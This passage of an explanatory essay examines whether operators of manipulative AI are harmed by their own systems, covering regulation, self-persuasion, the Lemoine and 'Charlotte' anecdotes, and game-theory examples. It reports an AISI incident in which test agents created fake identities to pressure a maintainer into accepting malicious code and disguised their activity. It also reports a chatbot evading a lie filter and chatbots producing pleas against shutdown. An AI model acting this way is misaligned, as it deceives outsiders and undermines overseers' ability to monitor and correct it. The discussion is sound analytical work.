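That is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Regulators have more power over the companies an operator relies on to reach people. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risk that someone will use them for deliberate manipulation.

### Whether broader bans would catch honest persuasion

Legislators could close some of these gaps by dropping the requirement of harm, but the ban might then cover a lot of ordinary speech. Most advertisements appeal to emotion, good canvassers talk about what matters to each voter, and a doctor may frighten a smoker for his own good. A similar concern led a US federal judge in 2024 to block most of a Californian law against deceptive AI-made election material because it restricted too much protected speech.

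The European Commission says the bans do not affect "lawful persuasion". A system that persuades lawfully is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and lets people judge that information for themselves. Advertising is not inherently manipulative, and the Commission accepts personalised advertisements that reflect people's preferences without exploiting their weaknesses. It also says the ban does not apply to a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort.

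This answer should reassure advertisers and health services, but the smoking example lets a company influence people outside their awareness as long as the result is good for them. That is the process harm El-Sayed and colleagues object to. Much ordinary advertising also doesn't meet the definition of lawful persuasion, because it seldom explains its aims or mentions a product's faults. In practice, it is mainly the condition on harm that protects honest persuaders, and it protects the companion app too.

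Narrow rules about particular practices avoid much of this problem. A rule could forbid an app from obstructing people who say goodbye, or from using what they confide about a bereavement to sell them a subscription, without restricting political speeches or advice about smoking. Such rules are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can test for the practice without proving its effect on anyone. But they cover only the tricks that legislators have thought of, and a system trained to increase renewals may find others.

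## Whether operators are harmed by their own systems

Legislators can only forbid the kinds of manipulation they anticipate, but operators might avoid manipulation for their own sake if it harmed them too. Several writers on AI safety believe it would, because operators might use a manipulative system to entrench their own mistakes, fall under its influence, lose control of it, or destroy the trust they depend on. These arguments rest mostly on reasoning and anecdote, and Kokotajlo labelled his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk "speculation".

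### Operators who persuade themselves

Kokotajlo expects people to use persuasion tools on themselves as well as on outsiders, because many want to be firmer believers in what they already believe. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people will use these tools to strengthen their own commitment to an ideology, or that of their fellow members.
2. The tools strengthen whatever beliefs people feed into them, whether true or false.
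3. Everyone's worldview contains some mistakes.
4. People who use the tools in this way will therefore find it harder to correct their mistakes.

The third premise is hard to deny, since even the great philosophers were wrong about some things. The tools wouldn't need to be very powerful either. Kokotajlo thinks an effect of a few percentage points would matter to society. Movements also have plenty of their own chat logs and emails, which they can use to learn what keeps members loyal.

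Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with a story in which some people, as a joke, program a tool to persuade its users to fill the world with paper clips, and then try it on themselves. It persuades them, and while their enthusiasm lasts they decide to keep using it so that they never change their minds. He considers the story very unrealistic, but he thinks people will do something similar with their religion or politics.

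Another example, with invented numbers, shows why the users might be pleased with the result. Suppose a movement holds 100 beliefs on disputed questions, 20 of them false. Each year its members drop 10 per cent of the false beliefs, because events contradict them, and 2 per cent of the true ones by accident. After ten years they hold about 72 of the original beliefs, 7 of them false. If a tool halves both rates, they hold about 84, 12 of them false. They have kept more of their true beliefs, but 14 per cent of their remaining beliefs are false, compared with 10 per cent without the tool.

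Cheng and colleagues found that people were keener to return to a chatbot that took their side, which is some evidence that people would choose such tools. But it falls far short of showing that a movement's leaders would talk themselves into lasting errors. People can also use AI to find their mistakes. Conversations with an AI have weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and anyone can ask a chatbot to argue against their own opinions. The argument that operators are harmed by their own systems applies to those who prefer reassurance, and nobody knows how many do.

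### Ideologies that spread themselves

Barnes applies a similar argument to whole populations. People generally want to keep their ideology and pass it on, and the ideologies that encourage this most strongly tend to grow. At present, this growth is limited because children often reject their parents' views, converts absorb a doctrine imperfectly, and people encounter facts that contradict false claims. Highly persuasive AI would weaken all these limits. An ideology's success would then depend mainly on how well it spreads and less on whether it is true.

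Small changes in how well parents pass on their views could add up over generations. If 70 per cent of each generation keeps its parents' ideology, only about 34 per cent of families still hold the original ideology after three generations. If AI tutors and companions raised the figure to 95 per cent, about 86 per cent of families would still hold it.

Barnes cites 2016 polls as evidence that people care what their children believe: about a quarter of Britons and 40 per cent of Americans said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing party. In her worst cases, society splits into groups that cannot cooperate, or an authoritarian government becomes impossible to remove. Kokotajlo expected ideologies to become fewer and larger and to split less often, because a central tool would standardise what members believe.

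The leaders of a winning ideology might not feel harmed, since they would have got what they wanted, but they would have lost the chance to discover that they were wrong. For example, a plantation owner who had permanently fixed his descendants' opinions in 1750 would probably have fixed them in favour of slavery.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that we might approve of the values that win. In most conflicts, at least one side benefits from pushing people towards values they find attractive, so the most attractive values are probably common already. The values that win with AI's help should therefore be fairly familiar, and a campaign for paper clips would lose to almost any normal human cause. If people think carefully about what they want, they may find improved versions of their present values most attractive. The reader added that any change in how people argue, including better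 education, affects which values succeed.

Kokotajlo agreed about the paper clips. But he doubted that ideas evolve fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change, so the values best suited to spreading in the new conditions may not be common yet. He also saw no reason to assume that attractive values are good, even in a stable world.

The reader's reply suggests that bizarre outcomes are unlikely, but familiar values can also be harmful. Many people, for example, have believed that their own nation deserves to rule its neighbours. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, argued in 2018 that an AI working for someone with simple, fixed goals may also have an advantage over one working for people who are unsure what is right, because certainty is easier to promote and defend. Competition between such systems could therefore favour the operators who are least likely to notice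 their own mistakes.

All this requires much more powerful persuasion than experiments have found. The effect of a single political conversation with an AI had almost disappeared after ten months. Barnes admitted that people who worry about a decline in public reasoning have usually been wrong. Her argument is better as a warning about generations of AI tutors and companions than as a description of present chatbots.

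### People who work with the system every day

The people who build a chatbot may talk to it for hours a day, often using versions without the final safeguards. If influence grows with time and trust, they are more exposed than most customers. This exposure harms the operator only if the builders' technical knowledge also fails to protect them. The main evidence that it can fail comes from two anecdotes.

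In the first case, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), he became more concerned when its replies turned to its rights and personhood. By June 2022 he was saying publicly that it was sentient. He said that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

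Google put Lemoine on paid leave. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the company accused him of leaking confidential information and trying to hire a lawyer, and that experts overwhelmingly rejected his claim. In *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine replied that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney and that he had only introduced them. Google later dismissed Lemoine, whose job had been to test the system and who had ended up taking its side against the company.

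The second anecdote comes from a software engineer who had studied AI safety for years and had thought Lemoine was mad. In January 2023 he described on LessWrong how he had set up a chatbot character called Charlotte to be an ideal girlfriend. He talked to it for hours without a break and came to prefer its company to almost anyone else's he knew. Eventually the character asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment. He answered that he could not free it because he had no access to the model's code or parameters.

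He then began planning to recreate Charlotte by training a better model on their conversations. A friend later pointed out that this would have taught the model his psychological weaknesses. The character's influence on him ended when he restarted the conversation and it described how it manipulated people through comfort and intimacy.

His expertise seems to have given him better excuses for believing in Charlotte. He reasoned that human personalities are also just patterns running on physical hardware, so either he and Charlotte both existed or neither did. But he was depressed and had recently left a relationship. One commenter thought he had protected the illusion by changing the subject whenever a reply made no sense. Another thought he had chosen to deceive himself because he wanted the experience.

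Two anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, and we hear about such cases because they are unusual. Other staff at Google investigated Lemoine's claim, and the company rejected it. However, one captivated employee with the access the second engineer lacked could do serious damage by copying the model's parameters and releasing them.

Staff could also misjudge a product without falling in love with it, as OpenAI's managers did when they released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. People may even misjudge AI safety. One warning sign listed in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay for ordinary users, is believing that you and your chatbot have discovered a new framework for AI alignment. A developer that relied on its own chatbot for safety research would need to watch for the same mistake.

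Wei Dai argues that even an AI trying to help could mislead the people it serves. If someone asks it to find what he would like most, or the most convincing argument about how to live, it searches many possibilities for one that affects him strongly. It may find one that exploits a flaw in his judgement. Similarly, a carefully altered picture can make image-recognition software mistake one object for another.

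One AI safety researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when something seems wrong, and that such reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those humans evolved in. Wei Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can fail in the same direction when someone wants a conclusion to be true. In the engineer's account of Charlotte, for example, he felt that it was a person and then reasoned his way to the same view.

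Operators can take precautions, such as rotating the staff who talk to a system and having people who never use it review its transcripts. Barnes suggested building tools that would convey a message's ideas without its charm. Another commenter, who had spent hundreds of hours with language models, found that seeing many alternative replies to the same message made a character less convincing. This may not work for everyone, since the engineer had also generated alternative replies and explained the contradictions away.

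### Systems that manipulate whoever is in the way

An operator may lose control of how a system uses its skill at manipulation. This could happen if the system can apply what it has learned about influencing customers to other people, and if its training or instructions reward it for results. It might then manipulate overseers or outsiders who could prevent those results, unless something specifically stops it from doing so.

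Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, found something similar in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AI agents, which work on a task over many steps, had to find their way through a simulated computer network. In ten runs, they also acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

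In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

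AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them to avoid deception. It had also given them internet access, disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs mistakenly made the task look impossible to complete within the rules. AISI does not yet know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the right instructions, so the mistakes do not explain all of the misbehaviour.

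The incident supports the claim that a system may manipulate outsiders as a means to an unrelated goal. It does not show that a system trained to manipulate customers would also manipulate its overseers, because the agents had not been learning from customers and AISI found no attempt to attack its own systems. The incident still burdened AISI, which had to stop the tests, restrict its staff's access to the most capable models, and contact the people affected, though it found no evidence of real harm to them.

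Unlike customers, overseers can read every message, compare many runs and switch the system off, but these advantages help only if they are monitoring the system. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow these agents as they worked, and the agents' unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Staff discovered it because one agent's use of Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, set off a general security alert.

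A system can also mislead an operator without targeting the operator. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about bookings, the chatbot switched to discouraging users from taking the trips. An operator that looked only at the filter's results would think it had solved the problem.

Switching a system off is a safeguard only if people are willing to do it. LaMDA produced statements about fearing being turned off, and some Replika users urged others to shut Replika down properly because their companions had produced messages about suffering when left alone. Barnes imagined companies using such pleas to turn the public against regulation, but the pleas might also make the companies' own staff hesitate to switch a system off.

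### Trust and honest information

Operators may also damage the public trust that they all depend on. If a manipulative method makes money, rivals will probably copy it. People who keep encountering it may learn to distrust chatbots, including the honest ones. A company that profited from manipulation could then struggle to convince people when it tells the truth, and so could a health service that never manipulated anyone.

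Kokotajlo quotes a writer who imagines a world where taking arguments at face value leaves people open to attack, so they ignore arguments and judge speakers by whether they seem to belong to the right group. One reader of the essay reacted more mildly after machine-written tweets fooled him, paying less attention to the news and going to a place ten minutes from home to use the internet.

So far, experiments provide little evidence that trust would collapse. In a study by Sabour and colleagues, most people who used manipulative chatbots found them helpful, and flattery increases trust. People may keep trusting these systems longer than they should. That would be worse for the public but better for operators, who would have less reason to fear a backlash.

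Rulers face a different problem, because they need to know what people really think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe's work on the political economy of dictatorship describes a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more people fear a dictator, the less honestly they tell him what they want, so he cannot tell how much support he has. Another economist, Timur Kuran, uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had privately opposed their governments without knowing how many others did too.

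AI persuasion could make this worse if a ruler rewards a system for apparent support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of people sincerely support him and three-quarters of the rest pretend to, so polls show 90 per cent. If a chatbot honestly persuades another 5 per cent of the population, the polls rise only to about 91. If it instead makes dissent seem riskier, so that nine in ten opponents pretend, the polls rise to 96. A system trained on poll results would learn to intimidate people rather than persuade them, and the ruler would think he was becoming more popular.

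Propaganda can harm a government even when it succeeds, because officials who sincerely believe it may make bad decisions based on it. Barnes gives the example of Lysenkoism, the mistaken theory of plant breeding that the Soviet government imposed on its scientists. If a ruler's AI persuades the officials who report on the harvest that all is well, the ruler may not hear about a shortage until people are hungry.

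AI might instead ease the dictator's dilemma. Kokotajlo thinks AI could measure people's ideology cheaply, and a ruler could read private chatbot conversations instead of relying on polls. He suspects that better persuasion tools would give autocracies an advantage over democracies. But people who know that the state reads their conversations will be careful what they say in them too, and even paid volunteers' chat histories predicted their votes poorly. Surveillance would probably help a ruler more with finding opponents than with learning whether his policies worked.

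### Whether self-harm deters anyone

Even an operator that understands these dangers may have good reason to go ahead. Suppose there are ten operators, and each gains 10 by deploying a manipulative system. Each deployment also does 60 of damage, for example by reducing trust in chatbots, and the ten operators share it equally. An operator's own deployment therefore costs it only 6, so deploying leaves it 4 better off whatever the others do:

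| Other operators that deploy | Result if it holds back | Result if it deploys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | −30 | −26 |
| 9 | −54 | −50 |

If all ten follow this reasoning, each gains 10, loses 60 and ends up 50 worse off than if they had all held back. Wei Dai made the same point about using AI to change other people's values, which can benefit the operator even when it harms others more.

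The result depends on how many operators share the damage. If there were only five, each would bear 12 of the 60 in damage from its own deployment, more than the 10 it gained, so it would not deploy. A single ruler who controlled every chatbot in a country would bear all 60. The risk of harming itself should therefore deter a monopolist more than a company with many competitors. But the example assumes that only operators are harmed. If customers suffered nine-tenths of the damage, a monopolist would bear only 6 and would deploy.

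Operators also have to notice the harm for it to deter them. If each of the five noticed only half of its share, it would count the harm as 6 and deploy. Damage to trust may take years to appear in sales figures. Damage to one's own judgement is even harder to detect, because people use that judgement to look for it. Someone whose AI has made him surer of a false belief will probably feel better informed, and the engineer who fell for Charlotte thought he was reasoning well. A ruler whose officials all agree with him may not see a problem either.

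An agreement among the operators could help, even if some refused to join. If two of the ten held back, each of the two would get −48 instead of −50. The eight that deployed would do better still, at −38, so each operator would prefer that others hold back. A member could also gain 4 by secretly breaking the agreement. If inspectors caught half of those who cheated, the fine would have to exceed 8 to deter them. Inspectors would probably catch far fewer, because personalised manipulation is hard to detect.

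The example deals only with harm that operators share. When an operator persuades itself or its staff become captivated, it bears much of the harm, so it has a good reason to prevent this. It can do so while still manipulating users, and it has less reason to stop as it gets better at protecting its own people. A company could keep its managers away from its companion app, have outsiders check its decisions, and still send the widower the message about saying goodbye.
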